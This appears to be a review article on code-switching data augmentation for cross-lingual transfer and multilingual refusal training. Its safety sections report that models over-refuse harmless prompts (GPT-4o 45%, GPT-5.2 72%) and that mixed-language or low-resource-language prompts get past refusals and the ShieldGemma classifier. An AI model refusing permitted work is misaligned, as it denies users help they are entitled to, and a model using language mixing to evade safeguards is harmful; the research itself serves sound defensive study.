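# Code-switching data augmentation for cross-lingual transfer and safety training

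## Code-switching, cross-lingual transfer and gaps in safety training

Code-switching data augmentation creates training text for language models that mixes two or more languages. A developer usually starts with text in one language, most often English, and either swaps some of its words using a bilingual dictionary or prompts a language model to write a mixed version. Developers hope that a model trained on this text will apply what it learned in one language to others. Researchers first tried this on ordinary tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and later on safety training. A chat model that declines a dangerous request in English should also decline it in Swahili or in a mix of the two, and mixed training text might be a cheap way to teach this.

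The method imitates code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence, which is ordinary speech for many people. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 43% of the world's population is bilingual and another 13% trilingual. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) explains that, strictly, code-switching is a change of language between sentences and code-mixing is a change within one. Most authors use the terms interchangeably, however, and "code-switching" in the broad sense covers both.

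A Hindi speaker who wants an umbrella might type:

> Mujhe ek | blue umbrella | chahiye.

It means "I want a blue umbrella", or word for word, "to-me one blue umbrella is-wanted". Hindi is the matrix language because it supplies the grammar, including the verb at the end, and English, which supplies two words, is the embedded language. The bars mark the switch points. Speakers tend to switch where the word order of both languages agrees (Hindi, like English, puts "blue" before "umbrella"). They avoid switching between a root and its ending, so they would not put an English "-ing" on the Hindi root for "buy". These are examples of word-level switching, while "Aaj bahut garmi hai. Let's stay inside" ("It's very hot today...") is an example of sentence-level switching.

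The umbrella sentence is also romanized, meaning its Hindi words are written in Latin letters. Formal Hindi would have मुझे एक blue umbrella चाहिए. People often type this way, with no fixed spelling, so "chahiye" also appears as "chaahiye" and "chaiye". This makes the text harder for software to handle because of how models take in text.

### How training in one language reaches another

A multilingual language model has a single set of parameters, and text in every language passes through it. Before that, a tokenizer cuts the text into subwords, which are common words and word fragments, and gives each an ID number; the model then looks up a vector for that number. English and Spanish both have the word "animal", so both can produce the same ID, and whatever training on English text does to that vector also changes how the model processes the Spanish word. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual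 Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) measures the overlap between two languages as the subwords they have in common divided by all the subwords that either one uses:

$$O = \frac{|V_{\ell} \cap V_{\ell'}|}{|V_{\ell} \cup V_{\ell'}|}$$

Two languages with 10,000 subwords each and 2,000 in common would score 2,000/18,000, or about 0.11. Hindi in its own script overlaps very little with English on this measure. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) treats romanization as one way to raise the overlap, because romanized text shares characters and tokens with Latin-script languages.

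Studies disagree on how much subword overlap matters. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kallini and colleagues shifted the ID numbers so that two languages had no subwords in common. They concluded that shared vocabulary does drive transfer. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reviews older experiments, several of which found only marginal gains from overlap, and notes that overlap may also make languages interfere with each other. Mixed text can link languages without relying on shared subwords. When "umbrella" replaces a Hindi noun in a Hindi sentence, the model has to predict Hindi words from English ones and the other way round.

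The standard test of whether these methods work is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which a model is fine-tuned on labelled examples in one language and tested in another for which it has had none. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) tested transfer on the task of labelling each sentence of a research paper by its function. It used macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights every label equally and has a maximum of 1. A small Qwen model averaged 0.611 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they differed. Scores varied widely between language pairs, from 0.355 for French to English to 0.655 for Chinese to Indonesian, which was better than the same-language average. Direction also mattered, since Japanese to Chinese scored 0.642 but Chinese to Japanese only 0.451.

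Transfer depends partly on how well the model already knew each language and partly on how similar the languages are. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that researchers widely regard similarity as the strongest predictor of transfer in fine-tuning, but found that it matters far less when the examples are in the prompt. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) notes that a few labelled examples in the target language can narrow the gap. Other methods don't seem to fully make up for a lack of plain text in the target language. In a study of Basque, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), models that had never been trained on plain Basque text did worse whatever else the researchers tried. Transfer is therefore most needed, and has the least to build on, in lower-resource languages, which have little text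 or labelled data available for training.

### Refusal training and the safety gap

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. Developers either write example refusals for the model to imitate or give it pairs of answers with the safer one marked as preferable. They measure the result by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. They also measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests, because a model that declines everything has an ASR of zero.

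Safety training data is mostly English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers selected from about 1,500 and found that nearly everywhere, the standard methods depend on large annotated datasets and a pipeline of human feedback, which most languages lack. According to the review, this shortage reinforces itself. Thin coverage in pretraining leaves a model with poor representations of a language, which limits later safety training, and the lack of good benchmarks makes the resulting failures hard to measure. The review also cites Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who fine-tuned safety-trained models on new or synthetic languages and found that safety got worse even though all the data was benign. That result is a concern for anyone planning augmentation.

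According to the review, harmful requests in lower-resource languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time in 2023, compared with under 15% in high-resource languages. Those figures are badly out of date for the strongest models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, the benchmark that helped establish the gap, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with ten languages and 81,900 prompt-response pairs. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between low- and high-resource languages was within one percent either way.

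The rerun's lower-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, though, and the results depend on which languages are tested. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yorùbá and isiXhosa. On directly translated harmful prompts, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 2% of the time in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yorùbá. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 1% of the time in English, 0% in Swahili and 8% in Yorùbá. The gap has shrunk a great deal, but its remaining size depends on the model and on how low-resource the language is.

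### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

The work by Akinode and colleagues is also the most useful source on mixed prompts, because of how they built and scored their benchmark. It has 986 prompts per language for most of the seven languages. Three hundred come from JailbreakBench, an English benchmark: 100 translated harmful prompts, 100 translated harmless ones, and the harmful set again with African names, places and institutions. People in Nigeria wrote another 343 harmful prompts in English, and native speakers of each language corrected the translations and localized them. The last 343 are versions of those new prompts that mix English with an African language within single sentences. A language model, AfriqueQwen-8B, wrote the mixtures from three examples per language, and one native speaker per language rewrote whatever sounded unnatural. IsiXhosa has no mixed set, for lack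 of time.

A second language model, GPT-4.1, classified each answer as "jailbroken" if it did the harmful thing, "refused" if it declined, or "deflected" if it did neither, typically because it was off-target. Across all the models and the three single-language harmful sets, moving from English to the African languages raised the average attack success rate (ASR) only from 15.8% to 17.2%. ASR alone misses nearly all of the change, because refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

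For 10 of the 12 models with complete data, off-target answers were less common with mixed prompts than with prompts entirely in the African language. ASR rose for four models and fell for eight. The table shows averages over six languages for some of the 12 models, along with the change from single-language to mixed prompts. The refusal figures are 100 minus the other two.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Off-target answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
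|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8 → 10.4 | 12.1 → 7.0 | 75.1 → 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 25.9 → 24.2 | 21.6 → 13.0 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.2 → 18.8 | 25.6 → 15.4 | 52.2 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 18.5 → 19.2 | 26.2 → 17.1 | 55.3 → 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.7 → 26.8 | 59.9 → 9.0 | 37.4 → 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6 → 14.3 | 12.6 → 36.9 | 73.8 → 48.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.4 → 4.8 | 20.0 → 40.9 | 71.6 → 54.3 |

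In the African languages, Gemini 3.1 seemed the safest model in the table, with an ASR under 3%, but most of its answers were off-target. Adding English words to the prompt removed nearly all of the off-target answers, and the recovered answers split about evenly between refusals and harmful compliance. For GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama 4, the recovered answers were refusals. This fits a pattern that Sheth and colleagues report in general language tasks, where mixing English words into another language often helps a model, while mixing foreign words into English tends to hurt it.

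Most of the ASR changes are too small to be reliable. Per-language figures in the single-language condition have error bars of around five points, and GPT-4.1's labels matched the majority of three native-speaker annotators on only 65% of a 1,500-answer sample (80% in Swahili, 57% in Amharic). Gemma 4's average ASR fell by one point, but only because of a 0.0% in Swahili that looks suspicious; it rose in four of the other five languages. The deflected class is also an imperfect measure of incomprehension, because GPT-4.1's instructions had it cover incomplete and evasive answers too. Even in English, Gemini 3.1's answers to 22% of harmful prompts were classed as deflected.

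Red-teaming studies, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, generally find that mixed-language prompts get past refusals more often than English ones, by amounts that vary with the model and the languages. On the 343 new prompts, the mixtures mostly did no better than English. DeepSeek 3.2, for example, had an ASR of 22.2% in English and 19.2% on the mixtures. A likely reason is that the researchers dropped any prompt that GPT-5.2 easily refused during collection, so the set leans towards requests that already work in English.

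GPT-4o refused 45% of the harmless prompts in English and GPT-5.2 refused 72%, which is high even for prompts that are deliberately close to harmful topics. Using African languages did not consistently raise or lower these refusal rates, but it made off-target answers more common, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 13% in English to 40% in Yorùbá.

These numbers combine two different failures. A model may fail to understand a request, in which case a low ASR doesn't measure its safety, or it may understand the request and fail to refuse. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls the low ASR that comes from misunderstanding "robustness-by-failure" and warns that the risk will surface as comprehension improves. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) accounts for this distinction by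 defining a cross-lingual safety gap, the ASR in a language minus the ASR in English, and interpreting a negative gap only alongside a comprehension rate, the share of prompts the model understood.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to a failure to refuse rather than a failure to recognize harm. The models tested often answered harmful requests in lower-resource languages while answering harmless ones as usual, so they had not simply broken down. The researchers could still detect from the models' internal activations that a request was harmful. Adding a vector taken from high-resource languages restored refusals, although it had to be applied more strongly in lower-resource languages. This vector is close to what others call a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that predicts and controls refusal. Akinode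 and colleagues, by contrast, consider comprehension the main bottleneck. Both could be right about different models and languages. The difference matters for augmentation because mixed-language training text that improves only comprehension could make a model more dangerous, roughly as English words did to Gemini 3.1.

### Three kinds of test input

Whether augmentation appears to have worked depends on the test data. Synthetic mixed text, made by a rule, a dictionary or a model, is easy to produce and resembles the augmentation data. According to Sheth and colleagues, bilinguals find only 60–65% of such text acceptable. The mixed prompts of Akinode and colleagues are also synthetic, but they are among the better examples because a person corrected them.

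Natural mixes, meaning mixed text that people wrote or spoke for their own purposes, are much scarcer in safety research. *Going PLACES* (2026) comes close. It uses mixed prompts that people wrote in challenges to find failures in image generators, though that is not quite an everyday purpose. The study ran the prompts and their English translations through ShieldGemma, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. ShieldGemma labeled 2.13% of the prompts unsafe in English but safe in mixed form. Since it labeled over 90% of prompts safe whether they were mixed or in English, more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English got past it in mixed form.

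The third kind is text entirely in one non-English language, such as a request in Yorùbá. Many of the people the method is meant to protect will write this way. Some side effects of mixed training would also appear in this kind of text, including language confusion, in which a model replies in a language the user did not want.

The main question about the method is whether training on synthetic mixes makes a model safer on natural mixes and single-language non-English text, or only on text that resembles the augmentation. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests written in English with a few words swapped for Yorùbá dictionary translations, score very well on similar sentences, and still answer the same request when it is written in Yorùbá.

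## Replacing words with a bilingual dictionary

Dictionary replacement is older than prompting a language model. It lets developers reuse labelled English text without translating whole documents or labelling them again, because the labels carry over. A film review that is positive in English still counts as positive after four of its words are replaced with German or Chinese ones.

*CoSDA-ML* (Qin, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that several later studies use as their baseline. Qin and colleagues tested it on mBERT and XLM, two multilingual encoders, which turn text into vectors for a classifier and don't write replies. These encoders are far behind current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the mixing procedure doesn't depend on them, and it also improved results for a recurrent network with no multilingual pretraining.

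### The CoSDA-ML procedure

Fine-tuning goes through the English training data in batches. For each batch, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each sentence. If the number is below a setting called α, the sentence goes on to the next step. Otherwise it stays in English.
2. It draws another number for each word of the sentence, and marks the word for replacement if the number is below a second setting, β.
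3. It picks a target language at random for each marked word.
4. It looks the word up in the dictionary from English to that language. If the dictionary lists several translations, the program picks one at random.

The dictionaries come from MUSE, a public collection, and from PanLex for languages that MUSE lacks. In one CoSDA-ML example, "it's a very sincere work" becomes "it's a 非常 aufrichtig work", with Chinese for "very" and German for "sincere". Later in the same sentence, "better" is replaced with a French word and "documentary" with an Italian one. People don't talk like this. The umbrella sentence mixes two languages at points where their grammars agree, while CoSDA-ML can mix five in one sentence at random positions.

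The last step does not take the rest of the sentence into account. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the right translation in context, and they treat the errors as part of the augmentation. Each time an English sentence comes up again, the program repeats all the random draws, so the model gets a different mixture with the same label. Qin and colleagues chose α and β from values between 0.4 and 1.0 using English validation scores, so they needed no labelled data in the target languages.

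### How much of the text changes

The settings α and β overstate how much foreign text the model sees, because a dictionary doesn't cover every word. Let c be the share of words that have an entry, averaged over the target languages, and suppose that a word without an entry stays in English. The expected share of replaced words is then

$$\alpha \beta c$$

and the chance that a sentence of n words comes through untouched is roughly

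$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\beta c)^n$$

where the first part covers sentences that the program skipped and the second covers sentences it selected but in which no word changed.

With α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the program replaces 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of words. A ten-word sentence stays fully English with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55¹⁰, or about 20%, almost entirely because the program skips 20% of sentences. If the dictionaries cover only 30% of words, the program replaces 12% of words, and about 36% of ten-word sentences stay fully English.

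Coverage also differs between languages. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has 14 languages besides English. If the program draws from all 14 with the same α and β, a language whose dictionary covers 90% of words supplies about 2.6% of the training words, and one whose dictionary covers 30% supplies about 0.9%. The model therefore gets the least practice in the languages with the poorest dictionaries, which will often be the lower-resource ones. In the published results with mBERT, Swahili gained 0.6 points on XNLI, the smallest gain of any non-English language. Low coverage may be part of the reason, but mBERT's weakness in Swahili probably matters too, since XLM gained 2.5 points in Swahili with the same method.

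If the developer mixes the data once and reuses it, a word that every dictionary covers has a 40% chance of ever appearing in translation. Redrawing the replacements in every batch raises that chance to over 99% after ten passes through the data, and the translations will come from several languages.

### What the mixing gained

Qin and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer from English. The table compares some of their scores with those they list for the same encoders without mixing. MLDoc is a set of news articles to sort by topic. Intent accuracy is the share of voice-assistant requests (about alarms, reminders and the weather) whose purpose the model identifies. Slot filling means labelling the words in a request that carry the details, such as a time.

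| Test | Encoder | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy, 15 languages | mBERT | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| XNLI accuracy, 15 languages | XLM | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| MLDoc accuracy, 8 languages | mBERT | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| MLDoc accuracy, 6 languages | XLM | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| Intent accuracy, Spanish | mBERT | 73.7 | 94.8 |
| Intent accuracy, Thai | mBERT | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| Slot filling F1, Thai | mBERT | 10.6 | 37.3 |

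The baselines complicate some of these comparisons. Qin and colleagues could not reproduce XLM's published XNLI average of 75.1. Their own run of the code scored 72.4, and adding mixing raised that by 2.9 points. This gain is a fair measure of what mixing did in their setup, but the published XLM result was about as high without mixing. The mBERT baselines for Spanish and Thai are figures that an earlier study published for a system with extra layers on top of mBERT, so part of the jump from 28 to 77 may come from the change of system.

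Qin and colleagues' comparison of static with per-batch mixing on the voice-assistant data doesn't have this problem. Static mixing, which generates the mixtures once and reuses them, reached 92.8 on Spanish intents and 74.8 on Thai ones. Redrawing the mixtures in every batch added two points to each. Slot filling improved more, from 75.2 to 80.4 in Spanish and from 28.1 to 37.3 in Thai.

English results mostly improved slightly, except that XLM's English accuracy on news articles fell from 94.2 to 93.4 while every other language improved. The loss is small, but few papers test what training on mixed data does to a model's single-language ability, according to *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of work on mixed-language text and speech.

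On ordinary tasks, then, training on quite unnatural mixtures of languages helped with single-language text, even though such text looks nothing like the augmented data. However, the model had already seen words from the test languages during training. Before the Thai test, for example, it had seen many Thai words inside labelled English sentences.

### Changing which words get replaced

The earlier system with extra layers comes from *Attention-Informed Mixed-Language Training for Zero-shot Cross-lingual Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Winata and colleagues, 2019), which replaced only words that matter for the task. Liu and colleagues trained an English model with an attention layer, which weights each word's contribution to the final decision, and collected the highest-weighted word from every training sentence. They kept the most frequent of these words and looked up their translations,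 which gave 20 word pairs for the voice-assistant data and 90 for a restaurant-booking task. The procedure replaces every listed word in a sentence, so a request to set an alarm can have both "set" and "alarm" in Spanish, although Qin and colleagues describe it as translating one word per sentence.

Twenty word pairs raised mBERT's intent accuracy from 73.7% to 86.5% in Spanish and from 28.2% to 70.6% in Thai. With a different set of word vectors, five pairs added 17.7 points in Spanish. Large gains remained when Liu and colleagues tested on Spanish sentences that contained none of the listed words. A model trained on "configurar" (to set) also gave weight to "establecer", which it had never seen, so it had learned more than the word list, at least for near-synonyms.

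CoSDA-ML, which replaces words at random, still did better, by 8.3 points on Spanish intents and 6.2 on Thai ones. But it also used whole dictionaries and a differently built classifier, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing words at random works better than choosing them by attention.

Krishnan, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Code-Switching for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Intent Prediction and Slot Filling*, objected that CoSDA-ML mixes in the languages it will later be tested on, so they removed all eight test languages from the pool. They used Google Translate instead of a dictionary and made five mixed copies of each English sentence about air travel. Average intent accuracy was 83.2 with English-only training, 85.9 when each word was translated into a random language, 86.0 when whole sentences were translated, and 87.1 when chunks were translated (the phrases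 that the slot labels mark off, such as "round trip"). On slot filling, English-only training scored 88.9, word-by-word translation barely improved on it at 89.3, and chunks scored 90.5.

Because the test languages were absent from the mixtures, this is better evidence than CoSDA-ML that models learn something general from mixing. For a model trained on intents and slots together, adding chunk mixing raised intent accuracy by 11.8 points in Hindi and 7.0 in Turkish, but did not significantly change it in Spanish or German, where it was already near 95%. On tweets in Haitian Creole from the 2010 earthquake, chunk mixing raised intent accuracy from 56.1% to 63.2%, about the same as translating the training data into Haitian Creole (62.6%).

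They also restricted the pool to one language family at a time, leaving out the test language. Romance languages helped Spanish most and Germanic languages helped German most, but Turkic languages helped both Chinese and Japanese most, although neither belongs to that family. *Incorporating Lexical and Syntactic Knowledge for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2024) compared replacement with the test language, with its relatives and with random languages, and likewise recommends languages closely related to the target. A developer who lacks a dictionary for a language might therefore get part of the benefit from a dictionary for a related one.

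Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Augmentation Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did without a dictionary or a translator. Pretraining had taught mBERT to guess hidden words from their context. Wang and colleagues gave it an English sentence with nothing hidden, and at each position read off its most probable word from a list of 10,000 common French, German or Spanish words. They made the swap if the probability passed a threshold. During fine-tuning they also blended the vector of each new word with that of the original:

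$$h = r \cdot h_{\text{original}} + (1-r) \cdot h_{\text{new}}$$

where r holds a random number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the vector. The model then trains on points somewhere between the English word and its replacement, which softens the effect of a bad guess.

Their XNLI average was 66.8, about a point above plain mBERT and 2.9 below CoSDA-ML. On PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can recognize paraphrases, they scored 84.1, against 84.8 for CoSDA-ML and 81.6 for plain mBERT. They then repeated the PAWS-X run with English synonyms only and scored 83.4. So 1.8 of the 2.5 points gained over mBERT came from varying the English. This suggests that some of the benefit of mixing elsewhere comes from seeing one sentence in several wordings and has little to do with linking languages. Studies that compare mixing only with unaugmented training can't separate the two effects.

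Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, kept the dictionary and changed the order of training. They scored each word's relevance by tracing a trained model's prediction back through its layers to the input. In "All the services were great", "services" and "great" matter most for the positive label. Training starts on plain English and then replaces the least relevant words, as in "All les services were great". Whenever progress on validation data levels off, the share of replaced words goes up by a step such as 0.1, until it reaches 1. To stop the model from forgetting the easier text, the scheduler keeps going back to it. At stage k, it draws data from stage i with probability

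$$P(i) = \frac{e^{i-k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{j-k}}$$

so at stage 3 about 67% of the data comes from stage 3, 24% from stage 2 and 9% from stage 1.

On PAWS-X, this easy-to-hard order scored 86.3, against 84.8 for the same system with random replacement. The reverse order scored 85.7, so a large part of the gain didn't require the intended order. Varying the amount of mixing during training may be enough. Limiting each mixture to one foreign language lowered the score to 85.2, which supports the CoSDA-ML practice of combining several. On news articles, XLM-R, a much larger encoder, improved by only 0.7 points over plain fine-tuning (87.9 to 88.6), while mBERT gained 13.1. Stronger models may need less of this help, although XLM-R's score on Thai slot filling still rose from 32.8 to 54.3.

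| Variant | What changes | Score, with random word replacement in brackets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-informed mixing (Liu and colleagues) | A short list of keywords | Spanish intents 86.5 (94.8) | −8.3 |
| Chunk translation (Krishnan and colleagues) | Phrases, with test languages left out | Intents, 8 languages 87.1 (85.9) | +1.1 |
| Self-augmentation (Wang and colleagues) | The model supplies the words | XNLI 66.8 (69.7) | −2.9 |
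| Progressive Code-Switching (Li and colleagues) | Least relevant words first | PAWS-X 86.3 (84.8) | +1.5 |

Only the chunk and progressive rows compare methods within a single study, and the differences there are under two points. The other two rows compare results from separate papers. The main advantage of attention-informed mixing and self-augmentation is that they need fewer resources.

Researchers also haven't settled how many words to replace. *Incorporating Lexical and Syntactic Knowledge for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Transfer* found that scores on PAWS-X and a voice-assistant dataset peaked when it replaced 40 to 50% of words, then declined. With every sentence selected for mixing, Qin and colleagues' method consistently beat the attention method only when the replacement ratio β was above 0.7. Mazumder and Anil conclude that researchers seldom directly compare different amounts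 of switching or different choices of words. Some adversarial methods avoid the question by searching for the replacements that most reduce the model's performance.

### When the replacement is wrong

Feng, Li and Koehn (2022), in *Toward the Limitation of Code-Switching in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, showed that the errors can outweigh the benefit. They replaced 15% of the English words in training data for two tasks that label every word, and tested on more than 30 languages. Average F1 fell from 74.73 to 74.59 for part-of-speech tagging. For named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations, it fell from 75.62 to 74.31, with a drop of seven points in Spanish. Part-of-speech tagging scores got worse as they replaced more words.

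In one of their training sentences, "How do people look at and experience art?", "experience" is labelled as a verb. The program replaces it with the Hindi अनुभव, a noun that needs a further verb after it to mean "to experience", so the model trains on a noun with a verb label. Krishnan and colleagues had a related problem when "round trip", two words with a label each, was translated as a single Punjabi word, and they had to rebuild the labels for each translated phrase. Feng and colleagues dealt with such mismatches inside the model, by replacing the vector of each swapped word with a weighted average of the vectors in the original English sentence. This raised scores on both tasks above those of plain mBERT.

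Refusal training attaches one answer to a whole request, so word labels are not an issue, but replacing a word can still change which answer is right. None of these studies involved training a chat model to refuse requests, so the following example is inferred from how the method works. Suppose the training data pairs "Where can I buy arms without a licence?" with a refusal, and Spanish is the only target language. Spanish has "armas" for weapons and "brazos" for limbs. If the dictionary lists both, then with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 the model sees the English word 60% of the time, "armas" 20% and "brazos" 20%. A refusal attached to "brazos" teaches the model nothing about weapons in Spanish, and it may make the model more likely to refuse people who write that their arms hurt.

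Mistranslations that make a harmless request look harmful are more worrying than the reverse. Developers include harmless requests with helpful answers to reduce over-refusal, and one might be "How do I get stronger arms?" If the program replaces "arms" with "armas", the Spanish word for weapons, the model trains on a helpful answer to a request for stronger weapons. A single example probably does little, since the answer will still be about push-ups, but it works against the refusals that the rest of the data is meant to teach. Feng and colleagues sample translations in proportion to how often each one occurs in aligned sentence pairs, which would make rare senses less likely to be chosen. Only a method that uses the context, as self-augmentation does, has much chance of choosing correctly here.

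Errors of inflection seem milder. *EntityCS* (2022), a method that swaps the names of entities, doesn't check whether the new form agrees with its surroundings, for instance in number. A request to buy "arma" (singular) without a licence is clumsy but still dangerous, so refusing is still right. These errors are a bigger problem in languages that put more grammar into each word. "I will buy" is "nitanunua" in Swahili, but the dictionary form is "nunua". The model is then trained to refuse requests containing a form that a Swahili speaker would rarely type on its own.

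Word order has a similar effect on a larger scale. Every mixture keeps the English order, so the model never trains on the request in Hindi order, with the verb at the end. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports gains from mixed training for English and Dutch but losses on grammar tasks for English and Chinese, which is consistent with the idea that swapping words works best between languages with similar structure. In refusal training, the model may learn to refuse the English frame "Where can I buy ... without a licence?", which a fully translated request doesn't contain.

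Missing dictionary entries look harmless but could do the most damage to transfer. A general dictionary will have "buy" and "licence" but may lack a drug's street name or the name of a chemical. The program then translates the innocuous words and leaves the dangerous one in English, so the model can keep refusing by recognizing the English word. Progressive Code-Switching would make this worse, because it leaves the words that decide the label until last. Attention-informed mixing would replace those words first, so its short list of keywords might be more useful for safety training than its scores on ordinary tasks suggest, provided that a native speaker checked the translations.

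A benchmark made with the same dictionary would not reveal the problem, since its dangerous words would stay in English too. Fine-tuning can also adapt models to the artificial text itself. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) applied the random replacement of Krishnan and colleagues to Romanian sentences, and models generally did worse on the resulting degraded text. After fine-tuning on such text, their scores on it were competitive with those for other kinds of mixing. In *Lost in the Mix* (2025), swapping English nouns for foreign ones cut a chat model's average accuracy by up to 0.11, and fine-tuning on similar swaps recovered part of the loss. Both papers measured recovery on text made in much the same way as the training data.

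## Generating mixed-language training text with a language model

Dictionary replacement ignores context, so it can translate "arms" as weapons in a question about push-ups. A language model processes the whole sentence first, so it is much more likely to choose the right sense. It can also inflect the new word and rearrange the sentence around it. Models have only been able to do this for a few years. *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (2023) found that two open models, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5-XXL, couldn't combine phrases from different languages at all. ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish, an English-based creole from Singapore, but its English–Tamil was mostly ungrammatical or meaningless. Prompting has since become the cheapest way to make mixed text, according to Mazumder and Anil, though the quality still depends on the language pair.

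A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. The developer takes a sentence and obtains a translation of it, either from a collection of translated sentences or from a model.
2. The developer writes an instruction that names the two languages and explains how to mix them, often with a few examples.
3. The model returns a mixed sentence.
4. A program discards outputs that fail automatic checks, for example because they contain only one language.
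5. Bilingual speakers read the remaining sentences, or a sample of them, and correct or reject the bad ones.

Some developers skip the translation and let the model supply the foreign words itself.

### Wording the instruction

The simplest approach is to give the model a persona, such as "You are a bilingual Hindi–English speaker", and ask it for a mixed version of the sentence. This is often too vague to keep the output mixed. Gupta and colleagues instead recommend giving a formal definition of code-mixing, which might set out the roles of the matrix and embedded languages. They cite a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a definition gave much better results than role-play.

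Another option is a mechanical rule such as "switch only nouns", which turns the Hindi sentence "Mujhe ek neela chhata chahiye" into "Mujhe ek neela umbrella chahiye". The results can be stiff, but the developer knows how much mixing to expect, which is useful for test sets.

*Lost in the Mix* used the noun rule in two ways. In one, a program matched each word to its counterpart in a translation, a grammatical tagger found the nouns, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the swaps. In the other, Claude replaced the nouns with blanks and, in a separate step, filled the blanks with words from the translation. Because the new words come from a translation of the same sentence, words with the wrong meaning should be much rarer than when they come from a dictionary.

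### Switching only where the grammars agree

In 1980, the linguist Shana Poplack proposed the equivalence constraint, which holds that speakers switch languages only at points where the switch breaks neither language's word-order rules. "I want a blue umbrella" is "Quiero un paraguas azul" in Spanish, with the adjective after the noun. A speaker can say "I want | un paraguas azul" because both languages put the object after the verb. A switch between the adjective and the noun violates the constraint, because "a blue paraguas" breaks the Spanish order and "a paraguas blue" breaks the English one.

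Kuwanto, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistics Theory Meets LLM*, turned this into a method called EZSwitch. A model, Llama 3 8B, translates the sentence, and an alignment program pairs each word with its translation. If pair i joins the word at position aᵢ in one sentence to the word at position bᵢ in the other, then two pairs i and j cross when

$$(a_i - a_j)(b_i - b_j) < 0$$

meaning that the two words come in one order in the first language and in the opposite order in the second. EZSwitch drops every pair that crosses any other pair. The prompt then lists words from the remaining pairs as words that should appear in the mixed sentence.

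In the Spanish example, "blue" and "azul" are both word 4, while "umbrella" is word 5 and "paraguas" is word 3. The product (4 − 5)(4 − 3) = −1 is negative, so both pairs are removed, leaving "want"/"quiero" and "a"/"un".

The test excludes more words in Hindi, where the verb comes last. "Want" is the second word in English and "chahiye" is the fifth in Hindi, so this pair crosses the pairs for "a", "blue" and "umbrella". All four are excluded, leaving only "I"/"mujhe". Applied strictly, the test therefore keeps "umbrella" off the list, although "Mujhe ek blue umbrella chahiye" is ordinary Hindi–English. The same will happen to most sentences with a verb and an object when one language puts the verb last. All three languages that Kuwanto and colleagues paired with English (Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam) do this. The model is asked to use the listed words but isn't forbidden from using others,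 so it can still write a natural sentence.

Kuwanto and colleagues compared EZSwitch with a plain persona prompt on three small models, using 150 source sentences per language. Three bilingual raters scored each generated sentence from 1 to 3. The table shows average fluency.

| Model | English source, plain prompt | English source, EZSwitch | Indian-language source, plain prompt | Indian-language source, EZSwitch |
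|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.31 | 1.29 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 1.83 |

With English sources, EZSwitch made no real difference, and all the scores are near the bottom of the scale. With Indian-language sources, the plain prompt scored about 0.17 points higher on average. The appendix instead reports a significant gain of 0.18 points for EZSwitch in the same condition, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Gupta and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such constraints drastically improve naturalness, but the average scores don't support that.

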